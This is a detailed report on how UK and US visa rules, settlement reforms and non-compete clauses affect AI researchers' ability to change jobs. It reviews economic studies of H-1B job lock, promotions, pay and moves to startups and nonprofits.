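Suppose both London researchers resign on January 4, 2027, because they think the lab's research agenda is mistaken. They work four weeks' notice, and neither has a non-compete clause. On March 1 both accept jobs at the same rival, which needs two weeks to prepare her certificate and application.

The timetable allows the Home Office eight weeks, the usual time for an application made inside the UK, and starts her 60 days on her last day of work. The Home Office generally counts the 60 days from its own notice, which may give her longer.

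| Step | Skilled Worker (she) | Global Talent (he) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives notice | January 4 | January 4 |
| Last day of work and pay | January 29 | January 29 |
| Could start independent research | Not on this visa | January 30 |
| Accepts the rival's offer | March 1 | March 1 |
| Applies to the Home Office | March 15 | No need |
| Must have applied or left by | March 30 | When his visa expires |
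| Starts the new job | About May 10 | March 2 |

She goes about 14 weeks without pay and he goes just over four. She may be able to pay for a faster decision, or she could avoid the gap entirely by staying at the lab until the Home Office approves the move. Staying is therefore her safest course, as it would be for an O-1 researcher, whereas he can resign before deciding what to do next.

If no employer will sponsor her, she might try to switch to a Global Talent visa, but 60 days is barely enough time. Applying for an endorsement does not extend her stay; only applying for the visa does. If she applied to Tech Nation on Monday, February 1, and the decision took the full eight weeks, she would hear on March 29 and have one day left to apply for the visa. She could submit both applications together, but the Home Office may reject the visa application if Tech Nation refuses the endorsement.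 She would do much better to seek the endorsement before telling the lab she is leaving.

### How the new settlement rules reward staying

A Skilled Worker stops needing a sponsor when she gets settlement, the UK's equivalent of a green card. The UK has no queue by country of birth, so Indian citizens wait no longer than Germans. At present a Skilled Worker can generally apply after five years. Global Talent holders can apply after three years if they have a research endorsement or if Tech Nation endorsed them as leaders, and after five if Tech Nation endorsed them as potential leaders.

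On November 2, 2026, the government announced a system in which the wait for settlement depends largely on earnings (Home Office, *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK*, 2026). The default wait rises to ten years. In *Earned settlement* (2026), Home Secretary Mahmood told Parliament that people earning over £125,000 and those on the "highest talent schemes" would wait three years.

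| Researcher | Present wait | Planned wait |
|---|---|---|
| Global Talent, research or tech leader | 3 years | Probably 3 years |
| Global Talent, potential tech leader | 5 years | Unclear, perhaps 3 years |
| Skilled Worker earning over £125,000 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Skilled Worker earning over £50,271 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Skilled Worker earning less | 5 years | 10 years |

The Global Talent rows are uncertain because the government has not defined its top talent group. Salmon (2026), in *How earned settlement will affect UK research*, reports that the government was waiting for a review by its Migration Advisory Committee before defining the group. The review, published on November 17, was broadly favorable to the Global Talent visa, which makes the three-year wait more likely to remain.

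The plan would free a well-paid Skilled Worker from her sponsor two years earlier than now, but it also gives her a reason to stay in a well-paid job. Suppose she earns £130,000 at the lab and wants to join a safety nonprofit that pays £48,000. If she leaves after three years, she can apply for settlement first and then work for any employer. If she leaves after only two, she no longer qualifies for the three-year wait. She also falls short of the five-year wait, which according to Salmon requires earnings of £50,271 in at least three of the previous five years. Unless the nonprofit raises her pay, she waits ten years in total and needs a sponsor for the remaining eight.

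Another reform would make that move easier to arrange. From spring 2027, the government will lower the minimum salary for each sponsored occupation from the median wage to the 25th percentile, although it will also update the general minimum for all occupations. Some small organizations that cannot meet the present minimum may then be able to sponsor a researcher, though she would face a longer wait if she took the job.

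Her colleague could make the same move in year two and probably still settle in year three. But he would need an income, because most applicants must have earned at least £12,571 a year for three years, according to *Making sense of the government’s earned settlement plans* (2026), a guide by the migrants' rights charity Right to Remain. The Migration Observatory's *Changes to settlement* equates the proposed minimum to working 19 hours a week at the minimum wage. Living on savings for a year while doing independent research could therefore delay his settlement, and a researcher living on a grant would need to find out whether it counts as earnings. Applicants also need a clean criminal record, no debt to the government and, from March 26, 2027, a higher standard of English. High earnings cannot make up for failing any of these conditions, according to the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway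 to Settlement* (2026).

The new rules will apply to people already in the country. The government expects to publish the first of them in December 2026 and bring them into force in January 2027. In November, Karen Bradley, chair of the Commons Home Affairs Committee, complained that months of delay had left many people unable to make major life decisions, according to the committee's *Routes to Settlement* (2026). On December 3, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee still asked for clarity about the timing in *Earned Settlement* (2026), a letter to Mahmood.

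In its reply to Bradley's committee, the government argues that most people affected can stay in the UK regardless, and that the reform only changes when they gain the extra rights of settlement. But for a Skilled Worker, those rights include working without a sponsor. The economist Portes argues in *Written Evidence submitted by Professor Jonathan Portes (RTS1292)* that later settlement would prolong the restrictions on changing jobs and so increase their cost. He concedes that there is little quantitative UK evidence on the question.

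### Notice periods and non-competes

Google DeepMind, based in London, has reportedly used non-compete clauses of six months for many researchers and a year for senior ones. TechSpot, a technology news site, attributes this to former employees who spoke anonymously to Business Insider. Some researchers were on paid garden leave during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in March 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Google called the clauses standard market practice, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*.

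These clauses bind British citizens and Global Talent holders as well as Skilled Workers. Because the field changes so quickly, a researcher who sits out a year may return to find her ideas out of date. But the clauses seem to delay departures more than they prevent them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported new data in August suggesting that the company had become less able to keep top researchers, though some of those who left may have worked in California, where such a clause would generally be void.

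A non-compete can harm a Skilled Worker more than a colleague who does not need sponsorship. If the lab puts her on garden leave, she is still its paid employee and her permission to stay probably continues. If the job ends and an unpaid six-month restriction begins, her 60 days to find a new sponsor run out about four months before she can join a rival. She would have to find a sponsor that does not compete with the lab, such as a university, or leave the country, while her colleague could stay and live on savings until the restriction ended.

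The UK government is proposing radical reform of non-compete clauses, according to *Labour markets in the spotlight*, an August 2026 briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. Abolishing the clauses would help both researchers, especially her. For now, either of them should read the contract before resigning, and she should also ask whether she would be paid during any restriction after the job ends.

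### Jobs in government

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, is an obvious destination for a safety researcher who is unhappy at a lab. It is part of a government department, and neither visa guarantees access to its jobs, although a Global Talent visa removes the need for a sponsor. Civil service posts are generally open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans. The two Indian researchers might therefore qualify when an American or Chinese colleague would not, although the institute may be able to make exceptions. Some posts may also require security vetting, which can be difficult for someone who has lived in the UK only briefly.

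### Does a visa without a sponsor attract researchers?

The first Ipsos evaluation found that 80% of Global Talent holders said the visa had partly influenced their decision to move to the UK. But 66% said they would have applied for a different visa if the Global Talent visa had not existed, according to a law firm's summary, Laura Devine Immigration's *New report sheds light on the pros and cons* (2022). So the visa may have been decisive for up to a third of them. The survey did not include researchers who considered the UK and went elsewhere, and it covered artists as well as scientists. Some holders may also have cared more about quick settlement than about the freedom to change jobs.

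The UK government issued only 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025, and the total was not rising despite official efforts to promote the route, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026).

The Migration Advisory Committee's *Talent routes review* (2026) mostly suggests that holders of a visa without a sponsor stay in skilled work, despite concerns that they might drift out of it. It found high employment rates and average earnings similar to those of Skilled Workers in the same industries, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. The committee estimated that those who arrived in 2022/23 would each contribute about £420,000 more in taxes over their lifetimes than they cost the state.

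Between 8% and 21% of that group earned less than £12,571 in their second year. The range is wide because some people with no recorded earnings may never have come to the UK or may have left. Low-paid artists account for some of the low earners, but not all. The committee called this concerning but recommended only small changes to the route. Its findings show that most carefully selected people do well in the UK when they can work without a sponsor. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if the government gave every Skilled Worker the same freedom.

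## How much do visa rules reduce job changes, promotions and pay?

Overall, people on US work visas seem to change employers about as often as similar Americans. Those waiting for a green card change employers less often, by perhaps a fifth to a third, and many of them change jobs soon after the card arrives. The average loss of pay is probably a few percent. Promotions may also become rarer during the green card process, but that finding comes from a single paper with serious weaknesses. None of this research covers AI researchers separately.

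Critics of the H-1B often call it "indentured servitude", arguing that a worker who cannot leave has to accept whatever the employer offers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that H-1B workers changed employers more than 1.1 million times between fiscal years 2005 and 2024. Each side can also cite economic research. *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (Hunt, 2017) found that 13.1% of visa holders had voluntarily changed employers over about two years, compared with 13.4% of US natives. *US Permanent Residency, Job Mobility, and Earnings* (Wang, 2021) found that "job lock" during the green card process reduced men's earnings by 4.7%.

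Economists treat this as a question about monopsony, which strictly means a market with only one buyer. Labor economists use the word more loosely for an employer's power to pay people less than they are worth to it because they cannot easily leave. The fewer staff an employer would lose after a 5% pay cut, the more of this power it has, and an employer that would lose everyone has none. Visa rules could add to this power by making it harder to leave, and the first sign would be fewer job changes.

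### Counts and rates

The Cato Institute's figures count the petitions that the government approved for H-1B workers changing employers. Approvals rose from about 24,000 in 2005 to a record in 2022, then fell to 63,865 in 2024. Cato put the record at 130,576 in June 2023 but at 123,888 in later posts. In a correction to its April 2024 post, it explained that some USCIS reports had swapped the numbers of job changes and first-time petitions since 2022, but it did not say whether the swap accounts for the discrepancy. The two totals differ by only about 5%, which hardly affects the argument.

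More importantly, we can't judge whether 123,888 changes is a lot without knowing how many H-1B workers there were, and the government's last estimate, 583,000, is from 2019. Cato divided the 2022 count by roughly 580,000 workers and got 1.8% a month, compared with 2.1% for US college graduates. Borjas (2026), in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*, divided the 2024 count by an estimated 680,000 workers and got 9.4% a year, compared with 20% to 25% for similarly educated workers.

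Cato's monthly rate is equivalent to about 21% a year. H-1B workers therefore moved almost as often as other graduates in one calculation and less than half as often in the other. Most of the difference comes from the choice of year, because the rate for 2022 would be 18% even with Borjas's larger population. Both calculations are rough, because some of the approved petitions were for people who had lost their jobs and had to move, and the benchmarks come from other surveys that may count departures differently.

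Cato attributes a jump in job changes in 2021 to that year's record number of green card applications, which meant more workers could change jobs and keep their applications. Both applications and job changes have fallen since 2022, though the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 presumably mattered too. If Cato is right about the cause, its figures are evidence that the green card process keeps people in their jobs. H-1B workers can move, but the number who do would depend heavily on how many have reached the later stages of that process.

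### Comparisons with American workers

Hunt used four waves of the National Survey of College Graduates, from 2003 to 2015. Respondents reported whether they had changed employers over about two years, and why. Hunt counted a change as voluntary unless the person mentioned a layoff or gave retirement or "other" as the only reason.

Hunt mainly compared natives with people who had entered the country on a temporary work visa and still held one. After she adjusted for age, experience, education, field and family, the visa holders' rate of moving was 0.5 percentage points lower than that of natives and 0.3 points lower than that of immigrants who had arrived with green cards. Both differences could be due to chance. In the 2015 wave alone, visa holders moved more often than natives, by 3.6 points, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

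Hunt and Xie (2019) published the final version under the same title, with the same main conclusions. Later papers usually cite that version, but the two count as one study.

The survey does not distinguish the H-1B from other temporary work visas, including the L-1, whose holders cannot simply transfer to a new employer. It also misses people who left the country during the two years and most of those who came for a short time. Hunt's main comparison leaves out people who arrived as students and got work visas later, which is probably a common route into research jobs, because the data do not show which visa they held when the two years began.

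Depew, Norlander and Sorensen (2014), in *Inter-Firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers*, studied a much narrower group, using payroll records for about 70,000 workers at the US operations of six large Indian IT firms between 2003 and 2011. Nearly all were Indians on temporary visas. To cover a full six-year visa period, the study tracked 7,779 people who had started before September 2005. By September 2011, 36% had quit and stayed in the United States, 50% had returned to India and 14% were still with the firm.

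The records do not show where workers went after they quit. Depew and colleagues assumed that nearly all of them joined another US employer, since they could not lawfully have stayed in the country without one. Quits were most common in the first two years, fell in the third and rose again in the fourth, after the usual date for renewing the visa. This pattern suggests that some workers waited for the renewal before they moved.

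Depew and colleagues concluded in a working paper that the visa workers they studied were not "effectively tied to the firm", contrary to what other economists had written. Wright cites the 2017 article version as showing nearly the opposite, that visa constraints significantly reduce job switching. The working paper does not compare the visa workers with natives, so it cannot show how many more would have left if they had been free to.

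These workers also had less to lose by leaving than many H-1B workers do. In 2008 the ten largest outsourcing firms, including the Indian ones, sponsored 6 workers for green cards for every 100 they sponsored for H-1Bs, while companies such as Microsoft, Google and Intel sponsored 64. Workers whose employer would never have started a green card application don't lose one by quitting, and may even move to get one. Researchers at leading AI labs are probably in a position closer to that of workers at Microsoft, Google and Intel.

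Depew and colleagues also found that a worker who earned 10% more was about 9% less likely to quit, a stronger response to pay than most earlier studies had found among other workers. They took this as a sign of competition between employers.

Even so, employers could have had considerable monopsony power over these workers. A common rule of thumb is to double the response of quits to pay, here 0.88, to get the elasticity of labor supply to the firm, *ε*. In the textbook model, a worker would then receive *ε* / (1 + *ε*) of the value of her work, or about 64% with *ε* at 1.75. The same calculation implies that employers had even more power over most of the other workers in the comparison, so the 64% cannot be attributed to visas.

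The response was also weaker in states with higher unemployment, and it disappeared when the unemployment rate reached about 12%. During the 2008–2009 recession, fewer workers quit and more returned to India.

### When the green card arrives

A more direct test is whether workers change jobs more often after getting a green card, which ends the restriction. Job changes should jump if the restriction had been holding workers back, and otherwise change little.

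Hunt found such a jump, of 4.7 percentage points, among people who had received their green cards two years before the survey. It had faded by the third and fourth years. Hunt used the jump to estimate how much these people had held back, but calls the calculation crude. The average wait was about four years, or two of the survey's two-year periods, so a jump of 4.7 points would make up for about 2.35 points in each. That is about 20% of the average two-year rate for people who had entered on work visas, which was 11.6%. The 2015 wave alone gives a reduction of 34%, but with a much wider margin of error.

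The calculation assumes that workers eventually make every move they put off. Some presumably never do, because the job they wanted is gone or they have settled where they are. If so, the true reduction during the wait is larger than 20%.

Hunt found that most of the jump in moves, 3.6 of the 4.7 points, came from people who cited pay, promotion or working conditions together with another reason, such as family or location. Moves made only for pay, promotion or working conditions did not jump. Hunt tentatively interprets this to mean that applicants will put up with a somewhat worse job to get a green card, but will leave if the job is much worse.

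*Permanent Residency and the Job Mobility of High-Skilled Immigrants* (Wang, 2017), an earlier conference paper, used the same survey but compared each person before and after they became a permanent resident. The rate of job changes rose by 66% immediately afterwards. The published article also reports an immediate rise and attributes it mainly to voluntary moves that people had put off while their employers sponsored them.

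The conference paper separates two causes of the earlier immobility, though a researcher can face both at once. Employers are less willing to hire someone they have to sponsor, which reduced job changes by up to 27.8%. Workers also do not want to lose their place in the green card process, which reduced job changes by at least 25.4%.

In *The Labor Market Return to Permanent Residency*, Kroft, Norwich and colleagues (2026) used better data, linking Canadian tax and visa records for about 25,000 people who had arrived between 2004 and 2014 on single-employer permits and later became permanent residents. They compared people who had just received permanent residence with others who had the same skill level and the same total wait but would receive it in a later year. Permanent residence raised the chance of changing employers by 21.7 percentage points over the first three years.

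The 21.7-point effect is very large, but the Canadian permits were stricter than the H-1B. A new employer first had to persuade the government that it could not find a Canadian for the job, whereas a US employer faces a comparable test only when it sponsors a green card. The workers also differed from AI researchers. Before permanent residence, 37% worked in hotels and food service, and Kroft and colleagues' measure of employers' pay excluded education, health care and the public sector. So although the result is good evidence that people change jobs when a tight restriction ends, it is a poor guide to how much an H-1B restricts researchers' job changes.

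### Why the comparisons disagree

Differences in how far workers had got in the green card process explain most of the conflict between these results. Hunt compares natives with all visa holders, most of whose employers never sponsor them for a green card. Suppose one visa holder in four is waiting for a green card and moves 20% less than she otherwise would, while the other three move as often as natives. If the natives' two-year rate is 13.2%, hers is about 10.6% and the average for all four is about 12.5%. That average is 0.7 points below the natives' rate, close to the 0.5-point difference that Hunt could not distinguish from chance. Visa holders can therefore look as mobile as natives on average even if some of them are much less free to move.

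The average is harder to interpret because Hunt's survey excludes workers who wanted to leave their employer, found no other sponsor and went home. Half of the long-term group that Depew and colleagues followed went back to India, and nobody knows how many would have preferred another US job. Hunt acknowledges that such departures bias the comparison but could not tell in which direction.

Natives may also be the wrong group to compare visa holders with. Wang found in a conference paper that permanent residents and naturalized citizens changed employers more often than natives, even after adjusting for other characteristics. If visa holders would move that often without visa restrictions, then moving only as often as natives would suggest that the restrictions hold them back. But Hunt found almost no difference between visa holders and immigrants who had arrived with green cards, so the choice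 of comparison group may not matter much.

The best-supported finding in this literature is that job changes rise sharply when workers gain permanent residence. Hunt and Wang found this using different methods on the same survey, and Kroft and colleagues found it in another country's tax records. The finding also doesn't depend on choosing a comparison group of natives. The size of the increase for H-1B workers is much less certain, and 20% is better treated as a plausible low estimate than as a measurement.

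### Pay

Wang found the 4.7% pay loss for men, which is $9,400 a year for a man who would otherwise earn $200,000. Employers did not keep all of this as profit, because their surplus was only 2% after the extra costs of hiring these men. Wright cites the 4.7% as if it covered all workers, but Wang's abstract gives it only for men. Workers who cannot leave are not necessarily paid less, since an employer may have one salary scale for everybody, and H-1B employers must pay at least what they pay comparable staff.

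Kroft and colleagues found that workers' earnings in Canada rose by 3.2% within three years of gaining permanent residence. Wright and others cite 5.7%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper. In that version, moves to better-paying firms accounted for about 56% of the gain, so raises from existing employers could have explained some of the rest. In the revised version, such moves account for all of the gain, and Kroft and colleagues found no clear sign that people who stayed with the same employer were paid more. They could not rule out that people who switched also bargained for better pay at their new firms.

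Greater mobility does not always raise pay. Kroft and colleagues cite a large New Zealand study by Townsend and Allan, in which looser restrictions led to more job changes but no increase in earnings.

The Canadian gains were larger for low-skilled workers, who were more likely to start at low-paying firms. A researcher at a leading AI lab already works for one of the best-paying employers in the economy, so she probably has less pay to gain by moving. She may want to leave for a nonprofit that pays a third as much because she prefers its research. That move would appear as a loss in earnings data, even though she got the job she wanted. Studies of pay can therefore miss most of the harm that visa restrictions do to someone who cares mainly about what she works on.

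These estimates may also be too low because when one worker becomes a permanent resident, her employer still has many others who cannot leave, so it has little need to change its pay policy. Kroft and colleagues used a model to estimate what would happen if every temporary worker could move freely. Wages rose more in the model than they do when a single worker gets permanent residence, because firms had to compete to keep their staff. Canadian workers' wages also rose, and profits fell. The results depend on the model's assumptions, and Kroft and colleagues advise interpreting them cautiously.

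Borjas reports a much larger figure. New H-1B workers at companies subject to the cap earned about 15% less than natives of the same age, sex and education in the same occupation, industry and metropolitan area. Over six years, that saves an employer more than $100,000 per worker. But the 15% doesn't measure how much immobility lowers pay, because it compares new hires with natives who may have been in their jobs for years, a problem Borjas discusses. It also reflects any other differences between the two groups that the data don't capture.

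Estimates of the pay gap between H-1B workers and natives vary widely. Borjas cites one study that found H-1B workers earning 10% less at a large accounting firm, another that put the gap at 20% to 40%, and a third that found them earning more than natives. Studies that follow workers through a change of status better isolate the visa's effect on pay, and the two best put it at 3% to 5%. For comparison, Borjas cites research that puts the effect of non-compete agreements on wages at 4% to 14%.

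### Promotions

Wright argues that economists who look only at departures miss part of the harm, because workers who cannot leave also get fewer promotions and raises from their own employer. Suppose a lab makes $150,000 a year from a researcher beyond what it pays her, and a $10,000 raise would cut her chance of leaving this year from 25% to 15%. The raise is worth offering because it saves the lab an expected $15,000. If visa rules have already cut her chance of leaving to 5%, the raise can save at most an expected $7,500, so the lab would lose money by offering it.

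In Wright's model, the firm chooses the raise *g* that maximizes its expected profit from a worker:

profit = (1 − *x*)(*v* − *w*) − *i* × *g*

Here *v* is the value of what she produces, *w* is her wage, *x* is the chance that she leaves and *i* is the chance that she takes the promotion or raise. A larger *g* costs more but lowers *x*.

A second, opposite effect raises the number of internal moves, because some people who would have left for a better job take a promotion where they are instead. In the model, internal moves fall overall only if the firm earns a large margin on each worker. To reproduce the falls in the data, Wright has to assume that a worker produces about twice her wage, a margin of 100%. The usual estimates in research on monopsony, according to Wright, are 15% to 40%. Wright justifies the higher figure by arguing that employers have unusual power over people in the middle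 of a green card application. That may be so, but a model that depends on such a high margin does not strongly support the explanation.

The data come from about 5 million LinkedIn profiles covering 2005 to 2023. Wright identified likely H-1B workers and compared the same people before and after labor certification. Wright also assigned natives in similar jobs a notional certification date at a similar point in their careers. The table gives moves per 100 workers per year. An internal move is a new job entry at the same employer, nearly always with a new title.

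| Group | To another employer, before | To another employer, after | Within the employer, before | Within the employer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B workers from India | 33.8 | 24.4 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Other H-1B workers | 33.9 | 24.7 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| US natives | 30.7 | 29.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

Before certification, H-1B workers changed employers at least as often as natives, which fits Hunt's average. Afterwards they did so about 27% or 28% less often, within the 20% to 34% range that Hunt calculated for green card applicants. The fall in moves to other employers is more credible because two such different sources agree on it.

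Wright reports that internal moves fell by 58% for workers from India and 65% for the others. These declines accounted for 29% and 37% of the total loss of mobility, so counting only departures would miss about a third of it. The rates in the table imply a fall of 58% for both groups and shares of 31% and 32%. Wright calculates some of the published figures with different weights, which may explain the mismatch, but about a third is a fair summary of both sets of shares.

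Wright found no clear difference between computing jobs and others, or between people with and without advanced degrees, but the samples were too small to detect moderate differences.

The main weakness is that the comparison covers only the 8% to 9% of H-1B workers in the data whom Wright could observe both before and after certification. The paper also counts these workers inconsistently, giving 6,179 from India and 8,344 others in one place but using only 1,316 and 2,170 in the main regression. If the other 91% had no fall in internal moves, the internal share of the lost mobility would drop from about a third to between 1.7% and 3.1%. If their fall was half as large as that of the observed workers, the share would be 18% to 24%. Wright considers the first case extreme, but the data cannot rule it out.

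The dates are also uncertain. LinkedIn profiles do not show when a person's employer applied for labor certification, so Wright matched each profile to a government record by employer, broad occupation and date. At a company that files hundreds of applications, the matched record could easily be a colleague's. The paper's main text describes the key date as the day of filing, but its appendix uses the day of the Labor Department's decision, which can come 6 to 16 months later.

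People who are not looking for work may also stop updating their profiles, which would make promotions seem to fall when only the reporting had changed. Wright answers that total activity on the profiles did not fall after certification, which is fairly persuasive, and that internal moves recovered once green-card portability let workers change employers. But Wright treats everyone as gaining portability within about a year of certification, when most Indian workers would still be years away from it. Internal moves also recovered only among Indian workers, and not among the others, who reach portability sooner.

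Wright also checked the result by counting only internal moves with a raise of more than 10%, and found a fall of 66% to 69%. The salaries used in this check are predictions from a statistical model that includes job titles as an input, so the check depends partly on job titles, although Wright presents it as independent of them. The predictions also correlate only loosely (0.27) with wages in government records. Wright's estimate that ignoring promotions understates the total cost to workers by 33% to 39% uses the same salaries, so it deserves less confidence than the fall in internal moves.

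Wright does not consider a simpler explanation for the fall. In the model, visa rules are assumed not to directly affect moves within a firm. But a promotion that materially changes the job can undo a green card application, so a company's lawyers may advise a manager to delay it. Promotions would then fall after certification for visa holders but not for natives, as they do in Wright's data, even if the employer had never considered whether the worker could leave.

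The Canadian results somewhat support this legal explanation. If employers had been holding back raises from workers who could not leave, those who stayed should have earned more once they were free to go, but Kroft and colleagues found no clear sign of that. This evidence is not conclusive for US labs, because it comes from a different country and mostly from different kinds of work.

The reason a researcher misses a promotion may make little difference to her, but it matters more if she wants a day a week for her own project, which would not usually require a new job title or a new immigration filing. A purely legal obstacle to promotion would not make the lab less willing to give her that day, whereas Wright's mechanism might.

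## Can visa holders move to startups, small nonprofits or independent research?

A researcher on an H-1B can move to a startup or a small nonprofit if it will file a petition for her, but she can't stay in the country on a research grant alone. Visa rules seem to keep people away from startups more than from large companies. Economists have not measured this effect for nonprofits, so the claim that small safety organizations lose recruits this way is inferred from the rules and by analogy with startups.

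### The change in the green card queue in 2005

Until October 2005, the US government applied its country limits only when it issued a green card. Workers from any country could apply for adjustment of status once their employers had finished the earlier steps, and 180 days later they could change jobs under green-card portability. The law did not really allow this, but the immigration service could not tell from its old computer systems how many applications it already held, so the State Department let everyone apply. In 2005, the service's improved records showed that some countries were over their limits, and the government began applying the limits at the adjustment step.

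Indian and Chinese workers then had to wait five to seven years before they could apply for adjustment, compared with about a year for people from other countries. They would get their green cards no later than before, but would spend most of the wait without portability.

*Labor Mobility, Entrepreneurship, & Firm Monopsony* (Gupta, 2022) used this change to measure the value of portability. The data cover the LinkedIn careers of 130,090 immigrants who started their first US job between 2001 and 2010, about half of them Indian or Chinese. Gupta compared Indian and Chinese workers who started after 2005 with those who started earlier, then subtracted the change among other immigrants over the same years.

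In an average year, 14% of the whole sample changed employers. For Indian and Chinese workers who started after 2005, the rate fell by 1.1 percentage points relative to other immigrants, or about 8%. Moves to startups fell more steeply, whether startups are defined by size or by age. Moves to firms with fewer than 200 employees fell by 21%, compared with 5.6% for larger firms. Moves to firms less than ten years old fell by 15%, compared with 7% for older firms.

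However, only 2% of workers moved to a startup in a given year, while 12% moved to an established firm. Among 1,000 workers, the change therefore prevented three or four moves a year to startups and seven or eight to established firms. Startups lost a larger share of their recruits, but most of the workers who stayed would have gone to another established firm.

A startup is riskier for a worker in the green card queue. The government may doubt that the startup can pay the wage in the green card application, and the startup may close before she has portability, which would leave her only the grace period to find another sponsor.

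The change also seems to have reduced the number of startups. Gupta estimates that it led people to found about 12,000 fewer companies between 2006 and 2010, a fall of roughly 1.2%. US-born workers with many Indian and Chinese colleagues also founded fewer companies, plausibly because they could no longer recruit those colleagues. A US citizen who wants to start a safety organization could have the same problem if the people he most wants to hire are waiting for green cards at a lab.

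Established employers gained value after the announcement. Over the next ten days, companies with Indian and Chinese employees earned their shareholders $28.7 billion more than Gupta's model predicts. That comes to $104,000 per Indian or Chinese employee, or about 15% of a year's pay for each extra year in the queue. The best estimates are that visa restrictions reduce pay by only 3% to 5%. Investors may also have valued lower staff turnover, but the gap is wide enough that the estimated size of the gain is less believable than the finding that employers gained.

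Promotions within the same firm fell by 13%, far less than the 58% or more that Wright reports. Gupta argues that immigration paperwork cannot explain the fall, because a new job title at the same employer did not disrupt a green card application. However, cautious company lawyers may have delayed some promotions.

### Could something else explain the fall?

Gupta's method assumes that, without the change, the gap in job mobility between Indian and Chinese workers and other immigrants would have stayed about the same. Mobility among Indian and Chinese workers did follow a similar path to that of other immigrants before 2005, and a repair to the immigration service's records had nothing to do with the job market.

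Because the longer wait might have discouraged people who like to change jobs from coming to the United States, Gupta repeated the comparison using only people who had entered the country by 2005. Most of them had come as students and could hardly have anticipated the change. The group's rate of moving still fell by 0.9 points. Gupta also followed the same people over time and found that the fall came after the estimated date of the employer's immigrant petition, when the queue would begin to matter. Gupta found no sign that more of them left the country.

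Another possibility is that something happened in India or China that made people from there more cautious. Gupta tested this on people with PhDs, who supposedly qualified for EB-1 and so faced no queue. Their rate of moving did not fall, which suggests that events in their home countries were not the cause. But many people with PhDs apply through EB-2, which did have a queue. If the queue reduced moves, they should have moved less too, so the test is much weaker evidence than it seems.

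A better test compares people from the same countries in different categories. The wait reached about ten years in EB-3 and about five in EB-2, and the fall was more than twice as large in EB-3. Events in India or China would not obviously explain that difference.

LinkedIn does not record visa or green card applications, so Gupta inferred where people came from using their names and their first schools or jobs, and used the start of their first US job as a stand-in for the start of the green card process. Some of these guesses must be wrong, but random errors of this kind would normally make the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

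### People with PhDs

Diethorn (2023), in *Green Card Quotas and the Misallocation of Talent*, studied the same change among people with US doctorates in science and engineering, a group much closer to AI researchers. Among those who went into industry, graduates from India and China who faced the new delays were 7.2 percentage points less likely to work at a startup in their first ten years, a 42% drop. Most of the drop came from their choice of first job, which may be why Gupta, who counted moves between employers, saw no change among PhDs.

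The whole effect came from Chinese graduates, whose rate fell by 48%. Indian graduates did not avoid startups, even though their wait was longer. Diethorn suggests that they responded in other ways, such as building the record needed for an EB-1 or seeking permanent residence in Canada. The combined result for the two groups is weaker when they are compared only with temporary residents from other countries, but the Chinese result holds. An earlier study by Kahn and MacGarvie found no significant effect on work at small startups.

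The effect may be smaller now. Diethorn notes that since January 2017, workers whose employer closes have been able to keep their place in the queue if they find a new sponsor within 60 days. All the graduates in the study made their early career choices before then.

Beginning in 2010, Roach and Skrentny asked more than 2,300 PhD students at 39 leading US universities what they wanted in a job, then followed them into their careers (*Why Foreign STEM Ph.D.s Are Unlikely to Work for U.S. Technology Startups*, 2019). Foreign and American students applied to startups and received offers at the same rate. But nearly 16% of the citizens went to work at a startup, compared with nearly 7% of the foreign graduates who needed a visa, according to a university press release (Lefkowitz, *Visa Concerns Deter Foreign-Born PhDs from Working in Startups*).

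The survey makes several other explanations less likely. The foreign students were more interested in startups than the Americans, more tolerant of risk and less concerned about high pay. Those who began at an established firm and then got a green card were more likely to move to a startup than to another established firm, according to a passage from the article quoted by Inside Higher Ed. The study does not directly show that visas caused the gap, and it has no data from before the 2005 change. But its findings fit well with Diethorn's, which include earlier graduates.

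Large companies have another advantage in recruiting people who still need a place under the H-1B cap. If a recruit loses the lottery, a multinational can employ her in London or Singapore and try again the next year, as the economist Federico Mandelman explains in an Atlanta Fed article, *Immigration Barriers for Skilled Workers Hinder Young Firms* (Pendered, 2024). Startups usually can't do this. The article also quotes a recruiter for startups at Georgia Tech who worries most about the foreign students she never meets, because they assume that startups cannot sponsor anyone. A safety nonprofit that is willing to sponsor applicants could lose them in the same way.

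### How the cap can push people toward universities

Visa rules can favor universities over companies. When the H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, universities could still hire people whom companies could not. *Settling for Academia?* (Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado, 2019) compared former international students from most countries with those from Canada, Mexico, Chile, Singapore and Australia, who could use other work visas. Among those who graduated after the cut, people who depended on the H-1B became 7.1 percentage points more likely to work in academia, an increase of 31%.

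Some affected graduates seem to have settled for jobs they would not otherwise have taken. Those in academia became 5.5 percentage points more likely to work outside the field of their degree, while those in companies did not. The survey misses people who left the country, and only 536 of its 9,626 respondents came from the five comparison countries. Still, the number of affected graduates in academia rose, which departures alone would not easily explain.

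The increase was large for people with bachelor's or professional degrees and close to zero for those with PhDs, who apparently chose whether to enter academia for other reasons. So the study gives little reason to think the cap diverts doctoral researchers from labs to universities. The cap may matter more for an engineer with a bachelor's degree who wants to work on AI safety and could join an exempt nonprofit without entering the lottery.

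### Joining a small nonprofit

The hypothetical researcher at the San Francisco lab has already been counted against the cap, so a nonprofit of eight people can hire her without going through the lottery. The nonprofit files the same paperwork as a lab but pays lower government fees, as these figures for late 2025 show.

| Fee | Nonprofit research organization | Startup with up to 25 staff | Large lab |
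|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | $460 | $460 | $780 |
| Asylum program | $0 | $300 | $600 |
| Worker training | $0 | $750 | $1,500 |
| Fraud prevention | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $960 | $2,010 | $3,380 |

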